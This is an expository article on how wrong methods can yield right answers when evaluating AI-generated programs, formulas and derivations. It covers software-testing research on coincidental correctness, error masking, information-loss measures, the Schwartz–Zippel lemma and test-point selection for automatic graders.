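# Catching coincidentally correct outputs when evaluating AI-generated technical work

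## What a coincidentally correct output is

A coincidentally correct output is a right answer that comes from a wrong method. The standard example is striking out the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4, which is the correct value. No rule of arithmetic allows this, but anyone who tests the method only on 16/64 will accept it. People who evaluate AI-generated programs, database queries and derivations run the same risk because they mostly judge such work by its output on a limited set of inputs.

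Striking out a shared digit in a fraction rarely gives the right answer by luck, and the cases are easy to count. There are 729 fractions of the form (10a + b)/(10b + c), where a, b and c are digits from 1 to 9 and the method strikes out the two b's. In nine of them all three digits are equal, as in 22/22, and cancelling works trivially. It works for four of the other 720: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98 (Weisstein, *Anomalous Cancellation*). *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation* (Saha, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) starts from the condition for success, (10a + b)c = a(10b + c). This rearranges to 10/c = 1/a + 9/b, so each choice of a and b allows exactly one value of c, which is seldom a whole number.

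A tester can still collect any number of passes. ProofWiki's *Anomalous Cancellation on 2-Digit Numbers/Examples* shows that 166/664, 1666/6664 and so on also equal 1/4, and striking out the sixes gives the right value each time. A thousand tests from this family provide no more evidence than the first. The coincidence also depends on the base in which numbers are written. Saha and colleagues prove that in a prime base, such as base 7, it occurs only in trivial cases.

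Suppose every pair of n points on a circle is joined by a straight line, and no three lines cross at the same spot inside. For one to five points, the lines divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. The obvious guess is 2^(n−1), but for six points that gives 32, and the true number is 31. The correct formula is 1 + C(n,2) + C(n,4), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. This equals the sum of C(n−1,k) for k from 0 to 4, while 2^(n−1) is the same sum continued over all larger k. The extra terms are zero for n up to 5 and add a positive amount from then on, so the guess is right for the first five cases and wrong for all later ones.

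Digit cancelling fails on almost any fraction picked at random, but the circle guess holds in all the cases that are easy to draw, which people try first. A similar problem occurs in research done with language models. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI agents to develop economic theory, says that one weak point of its procedure is a numerical check that confirms a claim only for the single random seed it ran with.

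### Terms

An evaluator usually compares outputs against a reference solution, which is an answer, program or query they treat as correct. The oracle is the rule for deciding whether an output counts as correct. Barr, Harman and colleagues define it formally in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a function that maps a record of what a tester did and observed to true or false. For numerical work, the oracle normally includes a tolerance, the largest difference from the reference that still counts as correct.

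The agreement set of a wrong answer and the correct one is the set of inputs on which the oracle cannot distinguish their outputs. Any other input is a separating input. For the circle guess and an oracle that requires exact equality, the agreement set is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, and every larger n is a separating input.

A false pass is wrong work that passes a check, and a false rejection is correct work that fails one. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls these the miss and the false alarm. Its example of a miss is a program that takes ten hours to add 2 and 2 and return 4, which passes if the oracle checks only the number. The earlier circle example can produce a false alarm. Someone who spaces six points evenly will count 30 regions, because three of the lines meet at the centre, and may then reject the correct formula because it gives 31.

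Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is truly acceptable behaviour. A sound oracle can still allow false passes, because soundness concerns only the behaviour in one test. The output 1/4 for 16/64 is right, so a perfect oracle must accept it, whatever method produced it. If all the test inputs lie in the agreement set, no improvement in how the oracle checks each output will expose the method behind them, so the evaluator has to change the inputs.

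### Three causes of a false pass

Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018), in *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, use a small program that should return the median of three numbers x, y and z. One line sets the result to y instead of x, and it runs only when y ≤ x < z. Four of their six tests, such as (1, 2, 3), never reach the faulty line. The test (3, 3, 5) does reach it, but the program still returns the correct answer, 3, because x and y happen to be equal. Only (2, 1, 3) exposes the fault, because the program returns 1 when the median is 2.

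A fault can escape because no test reached it, because a test reached it but the output was still correct, or because the output was wrong by too little for the oracle to detect. The circle guess is off by about 3% at six points, so an oracle with a 5% tolerance would accept it there.

Strictly, coincidental correctness means only cases like (3, 3, 5), where the run executes the fault and still gives the right output. Many researchers narrow it further, to runs in which some intermediate value is wrong but the output is right. In looser use, the term covers all three causes, and many published rates combine them.

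An evaluator who sees only a correct output cannot tell whether the run never reached the fault or reached it and was coincidentally correct. The median program returns the right number on both (1, 2, 3) and (3, 3, 5), and that number doesn't show which lines ran. To separate the two cases, Abou Assi and colleagues had to insert two pieces of monitoring code by hand for each of 395 known bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java software. One detected whether a run had reached the bug, and the other detected whether the program's internal state had then gone wrong. A loose tolerance is easier to diagnose, since anyone who keeps the raw numbers can check how far the output was from the expected value.

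Each cause needs a different fix. If the test never reached the fault, the tester needs an input that takes the program down another path. If the output was coincidentally correct, the test reached the fault but its values hid it, so the tester should keep the same path and choose values that make x and y differ. If the oracle was too loose, the tester can use a smaller tolerance or an input that produces a larger error. A plain formula without branches can't have an unreached fault, because every evaluation uses the whole expression.

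Recalled and guessed answers are a separate case. A model may have seen the answer to a published problem during training, or it may pick the right option out of four. There may then be no wrong method that could be run on a fresh input, and so no agreement set to look for. A new problem, or a question with more possible answers, guards against recall and guessing, but it does little to expose a wrong formula if the new problem also falls in the agreement set. Counts of right answers with bad reasoning usually don't separate these cases. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), for example, counts any solution with a correct final answer and incomplete or incorrect reasoning.

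### What share of accepted work is wrong

Suppose that a share w of a system's outputs is wrong, that a wrong output passes the check with probability c, and that every right output passes. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is then

wc / (wc + 1 − w).

If c = 0.1 and half of 1,000 outputs are wrong, 50 wrong ones pass alongside 500 right ones, so 9% of the accepted work is wrong. With the same check, if 900 of the outputs are wrong, 90 wrong ones pass alongside 100 right ones, so 47% of the accepted work is wrong.

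| Chance that a wrong output passes (c) | 10% of outputs wrong | 50% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 9% | 47% |
| 0.3 | 3% | 23% | 73% |

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models with their own checked solutions, derives the same expression from Bayes' theorem. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, uses a more general form in which right answers can also fail the check. These false rejections raise the 47% to 53% if only 80% of right outputs pass.

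How often wrong work passes therefore has no single answer, partly because the literature uses "false positive rate" for two different quantities. Iyengar uses it for c, the chance that a wrong answer gets through. The 2022 paper on quantitative reasoning uses it for the share of correct final answers that rest on bad reasoning, estimated by reading solutions by hand. For a check with c = 0.1 and a system that is wrong nine times in ten, the first rate is 10% and the second is 47%.

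The share also varies with difficulty. In that 2022 study, an estimated 8% of a 62-billion-parameter model's correct answers on MATH, a set of competition problems, rested on bad reasoning. The figure was under 5% at the easiest of five difficulty levels and 30% at the hardest. Harder problems raise w, so the formula predicts such a rise even if c stays constant.

But on three sets of programming problems, Iyengar finds that c varies from task to task and rises with the ability of the model that wrote the answers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) took programs that had passed the limited tests of two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, ran them on much larger test suites, and found that a larger share of the weaker models' programs were wrong. Both results can hold because better models make fewer mistakes, even though the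 mistakes they make are probably subtler. For example, if a weak model is wrong 80% of the time with c = 0.05, and a strong one is wrong 20% of the time with c = 0.15 (invented numbers), a wrong answer from the strong model is three times as likely to pass. Yet about 4% of the strong model's passing answers are wrong, against 17% for the weak model.

The value of c also varies between wrong answers, which an average doesn't show. On MATH-500, a subset of the MATH problems, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight language models acting as judges, according to Iyengar. For those answers c is close to 1, so asking another judge adds little.

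Retrying also changes the chance that an accepted solution is wrong. Many systems generate solutions until one passes, and *Mining or Synthesis?* estimates this chance from the number of attempts. If the first pass comes at attempt N, the observed pass rate is 1/N. With c = 0.1, the paper's formulas put the chance that the accepted solution is wrong at 11% for N = 2, 44% for N = 5 and 100% for N = 10, where false passes alone would explain a pass rate of one in ten. The 100% is an artefact of a crude point estimate, because a single pass in ten tries is weak evidence of the true rate. The paper's Bayesian version allows for that uncertainty, and the risk still rises with every extra attempt. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI, makes a similar point about whole fields of search. If the check stays fixed, the invalid share of newly accepted results grows as fewer valid results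 remain to be found.

A rate measured for one model, on one set of tasks and with one check, therefore doesn't carry over to others. To use a published figure, an evaluator needs to know which of the two quantities it is, how often the system was wrong, and whether the system had more than one try.

### The reduced mass

When two bodies with masses a and b move under a force between them, physicists can treat the motion as that of a single body with the reduced mass ab/(a + b). Suppose an AI system derives (a + b)/4 instead. The wrong formula looks plausible because it has the right units and stays the same if the masses are swapped. If a = b, both formulas give a/2.

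Subtracting the correct formula from the wrong one leaves (a − b)²/(4(a + b)). For positive masses this is zero only when a = b, so with an exact oracle the agreement set is the pairs of equal masses, and any unequal pair distinguishes the two formulas. Many people would try equal masses first because the answer is easy to work out by hand.

A tolerance widens the set of masses for which the wrong formula passes. The error relative to the correct value is (a − b)²/(4ab), which stays under 1% when the larger mass exceeds the smaller by up to about 22%. An evaluator who tests masses of 1.0 and 1.2 with a 1% tolerance will accept the wrong formula, this time because the oracle is too loose. Testing the formula on hydrogen would expose the error. The proton has about 1,836 times the mass of the electron, so the true reduced mass is just under one electron mass, while the wrong formula gives about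 459 electron masses.

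## How an error disappears before it reaches the output

A fault in a program shows in the output only if a run reaches the faulty code, the fault infects the run by making some value wrong, and the wrong value propagates to the output. Voas (1992), in *PIE* (propagation, infection and execution), introduced a way to estimate the probability of each step and so predict whether testing is likely to uncover a fault. Ammann and Offutt later added a fourth condition in their software testing textbook, that the tester has to look at the part of the result that is wrong. Johnson-Matthews (2024), in *Model-driven Test Design*, a set of course slides on the textbook, calls this revealability.

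A fault can be hard for a test to reach. *Conditional Entropy and Failed Error Propagation in Software Testing* (Hierons, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of an absolute-value function that is correct for every input except −12, for which it returns 5. Someone who hasn't seen the code has no reason to try −12, so testers often measure coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests run. But full coverage only guarantees that some test reached each line.

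The faulty median program from the previous section, whose bad line runs when y ≤ x < z, shows how the probabilities combine. Suppose a tester picks each number at random from 1 to 10. Of the 1,000 possible inputs, 165 reach the bad line. The fault infects the run only when x and y differ, which happens for 120 of those 165 inputs. The program then returns the wrong value straight away, so every infection propagates. A random test therefore exposes the fault 12% of the time. With numbers from 1 to 3, four of the 27 possible inputs reach the fault and only (2, 1, 3) exposes it.

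In a run like (3, 3, 5), where x and y are equal, the program reaches the fault but no value goes wrong. Abou Assi and colleagues call this weak coincidental correctness. In strong coincidental correctness, a value goes wrong but the output is still right. The median program can produce only the weak kind, because nothing between the fault and the output could hide an error.

In *Squeeziness*, Clark and Hierons (2011) illustrate strong coincidental correctness with a correct program that adds 2 to x and a faulty one that multiplies x by 3. If the result is positive, both programs return its remainder after division by 4; otherwise, they return the result itself. For an input of 3, the correct program computes 5 and the faulty one computes 9, but both return 1. An input of −5 exposes the fault because both results are negative, so the programs return −3 and −15.

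The two programs agree on every positive odd number. Their intermediate values are x + 2 and 3x, which differ by 2(x − 1), a multiple of 4 whenever x is odd. A tester who tries 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 will see all five pass. The coincidence is weak at 1, because both intermediate values are 3, and strong at the other four inputs, because the intermediate values differ. An input of 2 exposes the fault.

A large internal error is no easier to see than a small one. In another example from Hierons, x should be 7 but is 3,248,943, and the next statement keeps only whether x is odd or even. Both numbers are odd, so the error is gone.

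A tester can sometimes state the exact conditions an input must meet to expose a suspected fault. *An analysis of test data selection criteria using the RELAY model* (Richardson and Thompson, 1987) does this for a program that computes X = U × V where it should compute X = B × V. If A ≥ B, the program then outputs X × B. For the mistake to change that output, U must differ from B, because otherwise X is still correct. V must not be zero, because X would then be zero either way. A must be at least B so that the program takes this branch, and B must not be zero, because the last multiplication would then remove the error. Zeros and repeated values, which are convenient test inputs, can therefore hide this fault.

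Test suites can catch many more errors when their inputs are chosen so that an error is likely to propagate. Clark and Hierons describe experiments on nine altered versions of two programs, in which a test suite succeeded if it revealed that the program's behaviour had changed. For all but one version, fewer than 23% of suites succeeded when the tester only made sure that the tests ran the altered code. A method called MATRIX instead picks tests in which the change is also likely to affect later values. With it, over 90% of suites succeeded for each of the four versions of one program, and the results for the other program also improved.

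### Masking as lost information

A wrong value disappears when the code after the fault produces the same output from the wrong state as it would from the right one. Clark and Hierons call this a collision. Code that maps many states to few outputs produces many collisions, so researchers have tried to predict error masking from how much information the code loses.

The simplest measure is the domain-to-range ratio, the number of possible inputs to a piece of code divided by the number of possible outputs. Abou Assi and colleagues illustrate it with a variable x that takes values from 1 to 5, where 4 is the wrong value. A statement that gives a different result for each value has a ratio of 1, and any error gets through. A statement with three possible results has a ratio of 5/3. In their example, it gives 1 both when x is 4 and when x is 1, as the remainder after division by 3 would. With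 two possible results, the ratio is 5/2, and 3, 4 and 5 all give the same result.

The ratio doesn't reflect how evenly the inputs are spread over the outputs. Suppose six equally likely states lead to two outputs. The ratio is 3 however the states are divided, but if five states share one output, two different states picked at random produce the same output with probability 2/3. If the split is three and three, the probability is 2/5.

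Clark and Hierons therefore proposed a measure called squeeziness, which is the entropy of the input minus the entropy of the output:

Sq = H(I) − H(O), where H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain a value is. If all inputs are equally likely and n_o of the N inputs lead to output o, the formula becomes

Sq = (1/N) Σ n_o log₂ n_o.

This gives 1.94 bits for the five-and-one split and 1.58 for the even one, so it ranks them in the right order. A function that never sends two inputs to the same output has a squeeziness of zero. *An Information Theoretic Notion of Software Testability* (Patel, Hierons and Clark, 2022) gives the example of multiplying two dice. The 36 equally likely rolls have an entropy of 5.17 bits and the 18 possible products have an entropy of 4.04 bits, so multiplying the dice loses 1.13 bits.

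Clark and Hierons tested both measures in simulations that randomly divided up to 100 million inputs among outputs. Squeeziness had a correlation above 0.96 with the probability of a collision. The domain-to-range ratio had a correlation between 0.58 and 0.89, which tended to fall as the number of inputs grew. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulations contained no programs or faults, and both measures and the collision probability were calculated from the same counts of inputs per output.

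Androutsopoulos, Clark and colleagues later gathered evidence from programs in *An analysis of the relationship between conditional entropy and failed error propagation* (2014). Failed error propagation is their term for strong coincidental correctness. They ran 7,140,000 tests on 30 C programs, made up of 17 toy examples and 13 functions from statistics and econometrics software. They introduced faults by making mutants, which are copies of a program with one small deliberate change. On average, about one test in ten suffered from failed error propagation. Hierons explains that this figure counts only the tests in which the program's state had gone wrong.

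The study compared five information measures, whose rank correlations with the masking rate ranged from 0.03 to 0.96. The best one measured the information lost in all the code after the fault, counting only states that the run could have produced on its way to the fault. The worst covered only the path that the faulty run took after the fault. It probably correlated poorly because a wrong value can send a program down a different branch from the correct one, and masking depends on the results of both branches.

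Patel and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the squeeziness of a whole program and its masking rate in 18 C programs. This is useful, but squeeziness describes a program's general tendency and does not depend on the particular fault. In the example with remainders after division by 4, two large random numbers would collide about a quarter of the time. With the actual fault, the correct and faulty values collide on half of all positive inputs, because the error is always even. Squeeziness also takes too much computation to calculate directly for most real programs, so in practice it is mainly a guide to what to be wary of, such as outputs with only a few possible values.

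Whether an error disappears probably depends more on what the code after the fault does than on how much of it there is. In Defects4J, the collection of real Java bugs, Abou Assi and colleagues found that strong cases ran more code after the fault than failing tests did, including more comparisons, divisions and remainder operations. But in *An Investigation into the Effect of Control and Data Dependence Paths*, Binkley, Glenn and colleagues expected longer chains of dependent statements to lose more information and found virtually no correlation. They measured the loss indirectly, by how hard it was for a search program to find test inputs.

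### How often tests run a fault and still pass

Abou Assi and colleagues summarise an earlier study by members of their group, which used 148 faulty versions of ten Java programs. Most were small programs from the Siemens benchmark, and researchers had planted the faults. Of 19,873 tests, 15.7% were strong cases and 56.4% were weak.

The rates varied widely between versions. In 41 versions no test was a strong case, but in another, 3,133 of 3,155 tests were. That is more than the 3,120 strong cases the summary gives for the whole study, so the overall figures are probably averages over versions rather than totals.

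Using 395 real bugs from Defects4J and the projects' own tests, the researchers counted 930 failing tests, 35,466 strong cases and 56,274 weak ones, or 38.1 strong and 60.5 weak cases for every failing test. Only about 1% of the tests that ran buggy code failed. Most of the cases come from a single project, the Closure compiler for JavaScript. Without it, the ratios drop to 7.2 and 8.3, and the share of tests that failed rises to about 6%.

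These strong cases make up 30% of the tests that entered the faulty method but only 2.3% of all tests, since most tests in a large project never run that method. Selection probably affects these figures too, because developers tend to quickly fix a bug that most of their tests expose, and such a bug may never enter a collection like this one.

In *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020) got a very different result with 386 of the same bugs. They used a test generator to call each faulty method directly, aiming for 1,000 runs per bug, and compared the program's state with that of the fixed version at matching points. In 258,372 runs, they found no strong cases. The bug had a visible effect outside the method in 54% of runs and changed nothing in the other 46%.

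When mutants replaced real bugs, 3.7% of runs had an error that was not visible outside the method. The researchers also ran the whole Closure compiler on JavaScript files from popular projects and checked only the file it produced. Of those 528 runs, 60 (11.4%) were strong cases.

These figures are easier to compare as a share of the runs in which some value went wrong. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in each paper, except the last, which is the published average.

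| Faults and tests | Runs with a wrong value that still passed |
|---|---|
| Defects4J bugs, projects' own tests | 97% (88% without Closure) |
| Defects4J bugs, generated tests of single methods | 0% |
| Mutants of Defects4J methods, generated tests of single methods | 7% |
| Closure bugs, whole compiler | 12% |
| Mutants of C programs, random inputs | about 10% |

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Jahangirova and colleagues list earlier studies with rates from about 5% to 78%, but some of those studies count weak cases as well as strong ones. Their own study of single methods does not really conflict with the earlier ones on weak cases, since 46% of its runs were weak.

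The gap in strong cases has more to do with how much code runs between the error and the check. Jahangirova and colleagues checked for wrong values as soon as the faulty method finished. The projects' own tests run an average of nine methods in Lang, the library with the lowest average, and 734 in Closure. Abou Assi and colleagues found that coincidental correctness became more common as tests ran more methods, though they describe the trend across projects as not very strong.

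In nine faulty versions of two other programs, NanoXML and JTidy, the state was still wrong when the faulty function finished in all 464 strong cases. The error disappeared somewhere in the code that ran afterwards. This is what one would expect if errors almost never disappear in tests of single methods but disappear more often in tests of whole programs.

Many real bugs also produce errors that cannot disappear within the method, because the wrong value goes straight to the caller. This was true of 35% of the methods Jahangirova and colleagues considered, where the fix changed a return statement or added an early exit. Their count of zero may still be slightly too low, because they did not compare values inside loops and would have missed an error that appeared and disappeared within one.

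The two groups also checked different amounts of output. Jahangirova and colleagues automatically compared everything that a method returned or changed. Abou Assi and colleagues relied on each project's own tests, which check only what the developer thought to check. They count a strong case whenever the test passes, even if part of the final state is wrong. Some of their strong cases are therefore failures of the fourth condition, where the error reached the final state but the oracle didn't check that part.

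I don't think these differences explain everything. On Closure alone, there were 89 strong cases per failing test, so about 99% of runs with a wrong value passed, compared with 12% when the other group ran the whole compiler. The 12% is uncertain because the JavaScript files triggered only 22 of the 132 bugs, and one bug produced 41 of the 60 strong cases. The 99% depends on checks that students wrote by hand to detect wrong values, and the researchers concede that some of these checks may be inaccurate. Neither figure is a good guide to how often masking will occur in other programs.

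### Checking intermediate values

Judging a long analysis by its final number is much like testing a whole compiler by the file it produces. It is also like testing a neural network by its output, because later layers can absorb an error in an earlier one. Jahangirova and colleagues recommend checking intermediate steps in such tests. They found no benefit from looking inside a single method with real bugs, so the useful places to check are probably where one stage passes its results to the next.

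An intermediate check adds to the output available to the oracle. If the tester of the faulty tripling program also looks at x before the remainder step, they see 9 instead of 5 for an input of 3, and the fault is obvious. Hierons points out that checking after every statement would eliminate masking but isn't practical.

The evaluator also needs to know what the intermediate values should be. Richardson and Thompson describe an oracle that holds acceptable values for points inside a program. A tester might take these values from a correct version of the program or a formal specification. This is harder with AI-generated work, because a correct solution may use a different method from the reference solution and never compute the same quantities. An evaluator who required the reference's intermediate values would then reject correct solutions. It is safer to check quantities that any correct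 solution has to produce, such as the number of records left after a filter that the task prescribes.

In weak cases, every variable holds the right value at every step, so intermediate checks can't expose the fault and only a different input can.

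## How likely a wrong formula is to match at the test points

If a tester draws inputs at random, the chance that a wrong formula passes a test is the share of inputs in its agreement set. With an exact oracle, these are the inputs where the difference between the wrong formula and the correct one is zero. For polynomials, their share has a simple upper limit.

### The Schwartz–Zippel bound

Suppose the difference between two formulas is a polynomial P that is not zero everywhere. Its degree d is the highest total power in any term, so a²b has degree 3. A tester draws each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set S with |S| members. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma then gives

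Pr[P = 0] ≤ d/|S|.

If the degree is 3 and the tester draws whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, a random test misses the mistake at most 0.3% of the time, however many variables there are.

In *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, Lipton (2009) names two ideas behind the proof. The first is that a nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots. This proves the one-variable case, because at most d of the |S| possible values can be roots.

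The second idea is to treat a polynomial P in several variables as a polynomial in one of them, x, whose coefficients are polynomials in the others. Let i be the highest power of x. The coefficient of xⁱ has degree at most d − i, so if the lemma holds for the remaining variables, choosing their values at random makes this coefficient zero with probability at most (d − i)/|S|. If the coefficient isn't zero, P is now a polynomial of degree i in x alone, and a random value of x is a root with probability at most i/|S|. These two bounds add up to d/|S|, so P is zero with at most that probability. Adding one variable at a time extends the result to any number of variables.

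Without randomness, a tester could need as many as (d + 1)^n points for a polynomial of degree d in n variables, according to Lipton. For degree 3 and ten variables, that is over a million. With one variable, degree 3 needs only four points, because two polynomials of degree at most d agree everywhere if they agree on d + 1 different inputs, as McBride explains in *A Polynomial Testing Principle*.

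In the circle problem, the correct number of regions is a polynomial of degree 4 in the number of points, n, and the guess 2^(n−1) matches it for five values of n. Those five matches would have proved the guess right if it had also been a polynomial of degree 4 or less. Because the guess is an exponential, the matches don't prove it right.

The lemma has roots in software testing. DeMillo and Lipton published a version in *A Probabilistic Remark on Algebraic Program Testing* (1978), before Schwartz and Zippel published theirs. Lipton recalls that they wrote it as running text because they thought software engineers would not look carefully at a formal-looking paper. He describes their bound as the weaker dn/|S|, although a reader commenting on the history points out that the 1978 paper contains a slightly stronger one. With either bound, a few random tests can replace an enormous grid.

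*On the Use of Transcendentals for Program Testing* (Rowland and Davis, 1981) considers using transcendental numbers as test points instead of random ones. A transcendental number, such as π, is one that is not a root of any non-zero polynomial with integer coefficients. Two different one-variable polynomials with integer coefficients therefore always give different values at π in exact arithmetic, so a single test tells them apart. Computers usually round π to about 16 digits, which removes the guarantee. With several variables, the tester also needs several unrelated numbers, because setting every variable to π would hide any mistake that disappears when the variables are equal.

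### The reduced mass at random points

The wrong reduced mass from the earlier example, (a + b)/4, exceeds the correct one, ab/(a + b), by (a − b)²/(4(a + b)). The lemma doesn't apply directly to this difference because it is a fraction. But the fraction is zero only where its numerator is zero, and the lemma does apply to the numerator, (a − b)², which is a polynomial of degree 2.

If the tester draws both masses from the whole numbers 1 to 100, the bound is 2%. The true rate is 1%, because the masses are equal in 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs. The bound is twice the true rate because a quadratic can have two different roots, whereas (a − b)² has the same root twice.

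A tolerance changes these figures far more. With a 1% tolerance, the wrong formula passes whenever the ratio a/b is between about 0.82 and 1.22. If two numbers are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the smaller divided by the larger is also uniform between 0 and 1, so it exceeds 0.82 in about 18% of draws. Whole numbers from 1 to 100 give almost the same result, with 1,828 of the 10,000 pairs passing.

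Lipton pictures the points where P = 0 as a surface in space, which a random point is unlikely to hit. With a tolerance, points near the surface also pass, and the lemma doesn't limit how wide that region is. Here it is wide because the formula's error grows with the square of the gap between the masses, so the error stays small when the masses are close. Making the tolerance a hundred times smaller reduces the share of mass pairs that pass only from 18% to 2%.

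| How the tester picks the two masses | Tolerance | One test passes | Five independent tests all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always equal | any | 100% | always |
| Whole numbers from 1 to 100 | none | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Uniformly from 0 to 1 | 1% | 18% | 1 in 5,100 (0.02%) |
| Uniformly from 0 to 1 | 0.01% | 2% | 1 in 330 million |
| Evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000 | 1% | 6% | 1 in 1.7 million |

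Even with the loose tolerance, passing five random tests is strong evidence that a formula doesn't contain this mistake. If the masses are equal in every test, the tests after the first add no evidence. Spreading the masses over several orders of magnitude also helps, because two masses are then less likely to be close in value.

These probabilities apply when the tester draws the points after the formula is fixed. If a system can see the test points, or keeps retrying against the same ones, it may end up with a wrong formula that fits them.

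### Why hand-picked points do worse

People who choose inputs by hand usually start with values that make the arithmetic easy. It is easy because terms vanish or become equal, which also hides mistakes. Setting a variable to 0 removes everything it multiplies, and setting it to 1 hides missing factors of that variable and wrong exponents on it. At x = 2, the expressions x + x, x × x and x^x all equal 4.

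The table lists six wrong formulas for the reduced mass, made up for illustration, and compares them with the correct formula at three easy points. The last column gives the chance that each wrong formula matches the correct one when the inputs are random whole numbers from 1 to 100.

| Wrong formula | Matches when | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 2) | Random pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a + b)/4 | a = b | pass | pass | fail | 1% |
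| √(ab)/2 | a = b | pass | pass | fail | 1% |
| a²/(a + b) | a = b | pass | pass | fail | 1% |
| ab/2 | a + b = 2 | pass | fail | fail | 0.01% |
| a/(a + b) | b = 1 | pass | fail | fail | 1% |
| ab/(1 + b) | a = 1 | pass | fail | pass | 1% |

All six formulas pass at (1, 1). Any pair of equal masses is a poor test, because the correct formula is half the harmonic mean of the two masses, and the first two wrong ones are half the ordinary average and half the geometric mean. These three means are equal when the masses are equal, so the test can't distinguish the formulas. Two other common checks, checking the units and swapping the masses, don't help either, because all three formulas have the right units and give the same result after the swap.

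People deliberately test formulas at points where a = b, which random sampling would hit only by chance, because these cases are easy. AI systems may well do the same when they check their own work. If so, the mistakes that remain would tend to be ones that easy cases can't reveal.

Special values are harder to notice in longer formulas. Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, a set of 57 physics problems, give the example of a photon with energy E that hits an electron at rest and scatters at an angle θ. The frequency of the scattered photon is

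ω = 1/(ħ/E + ħ(1 − cos θ)/(mc²)),

where m is the electron's mass, c the speed of light and ħ the reduced Planck constant. At θ = 0 the second term vanishes, so any finite mistake in its coefficient passes. If the tester sets c = 1, as physicists often do, a formula with mc in place of mc² passes at every energy and angle. Visible light is no better with a loose tolerance. For a photon of 2 electronvolts, leaving out the second term altogether changes the result by at most eight parts in a million.

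Testing a formula only at small whole numbers can miss an error. For example, adding (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) to a correct formula produces a wrong one with the same values at n = 1, 2 and 3. The lemma doesn't rule this out, because the difference has degree d = 3 and the test set has |S| = 3 values, so the bound is 100%.

A wrong formula can also match because the correct output is a common value. In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, which presents a benchmark of physics research problems, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) warn that answers in physics are often 0, 1/2 or π, whatever the system or derivation. The physicists who wrote the problems therefore chose quantities that distinguish right reasoning from wrong. The answers usually include something harder to match by chance, such as a decimal with several digits, a large whole number or an expression that depends on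 the dimension.

### Where the bound gives little protection

The lemma is most useful when one low-degree polynomial describes the difference over the whole range of inputs. Many programs apply different formulas in different regions of that range. *Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) discusses a company that sells one product for £5 and another for £10. It takes 5% off orders above £200 and 20% off orders above £1,000, with a further 10% off if the customer buys more than thirty of the cheaper product. These rules divide the possible orders into six regions.

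Suppose a program gives the 5% discount at exactly £200 as well as above it. If a tester draws between 0 and 100 of each product, only 21 of the 10,201 possible orders cost exactly £200, so a hundred random tests would miss the mistake about 81% of the time. A program that omits the further 10% on orders of up to £200 is nearly as hard to catch, because the mistake affects only 30 possible orders.

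The survey separates mistakes in the calculation from mistakes in a region's boundary. For calculations, it describes Howden's method of applying the polynomial argument to each region separately, with enough points to determine the polynomial there. For straight boundaries, White and Cohen proposed testing as many points on each boundary as there are inputs, plus one point just off it. In the pricing example, that means two orders on the £200 line and one just off it. Either order on the line exposes the wrong discount, so a well-chosen point is far more likely than a random one to catch this mistake.

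Faults at isolated values are an extreme case. Hierons's absolute-value function is wrong only at −12, so it has a 99% chance of passing a test at a number drawn at random from 100 whole numbers that include −12. The lemma still holds, but any polynomial that is zero at the other 99 numbers and not at −12 has degree at least 99. The lemma therefore guarantees only that the chance of passing is at most 99%, which is too weak a bound to be useful.

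The range of inputs can also hide a difference between two ordinary formulas. In *ERBench*, a benchmark for systems that recover equations from data, Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) point out that noisy data can't distinguish x² from x² + log x when x is large. With a 1% tolerance and the natural logarithm, the two agree for every x above about 17. A tester who draws x uniformly from 1 to 100 would accept the wrong formula 84% of the time. Testing x = 1 would not reveal the difference either, because log 1 is zero.

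Some formulas are defined on only a small part of the input range. One example in *ERBench* is log(5 − √(x² + y²)), which needs x² + y² to be less than 25. If a grader drew x and y from −100 to 100, only about two points in a thousand would give a real number, so a test with 1,000 points would have about two usable points. For their data, Kahlmeyer and colleagues start from one valid point and widen the range step by step as long as the formula stays defined.

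Rounding can cause the opposite problem by making a correct formula look wrong. The expression cosh²x − sinh²x equals 1 for every x. At x = 50 both squares are about 7 × 10⁴², and a computer that keeps 16 digits can return 0 for their difference. A tolerance wide enough to accept this error would accept almost any answer. Exact fractions avoid rounding where the formula allows them. Otherwise, the tester can use more digits or choose points where large terms don't cancel.

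### How graders compare formulas

Automatic graders compare formulas by simplifying them symbolically or by evaluating them at test points. A symbolic grader subtracts one formula from the other and uses a computer algebra system, often the Python library SymPy, to try to simplify the difference to zero. If the difference simplifies to zero, the formulas are equal, and this result doesn't depend on a choice of test points. But no program can decide equality for every pair of formulas, so a grader that treats a failed simplification as a wrong answer will sometimes reject correct work.

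CritPt uses both methods. For formulas, its grader starts with SymPy's equivalence check and simplification, then adds routines written for the particular expression if those are not enough. If an answer is too complicated for this or has too many equivalent forms, the AI system must write it as a Python function, which the grader runs on test cases physicists chose to cover meaningful ranges and edge conditions. For single numbers, the experts set the tolerance. The default for exact results is agreement to 12 significant digits.

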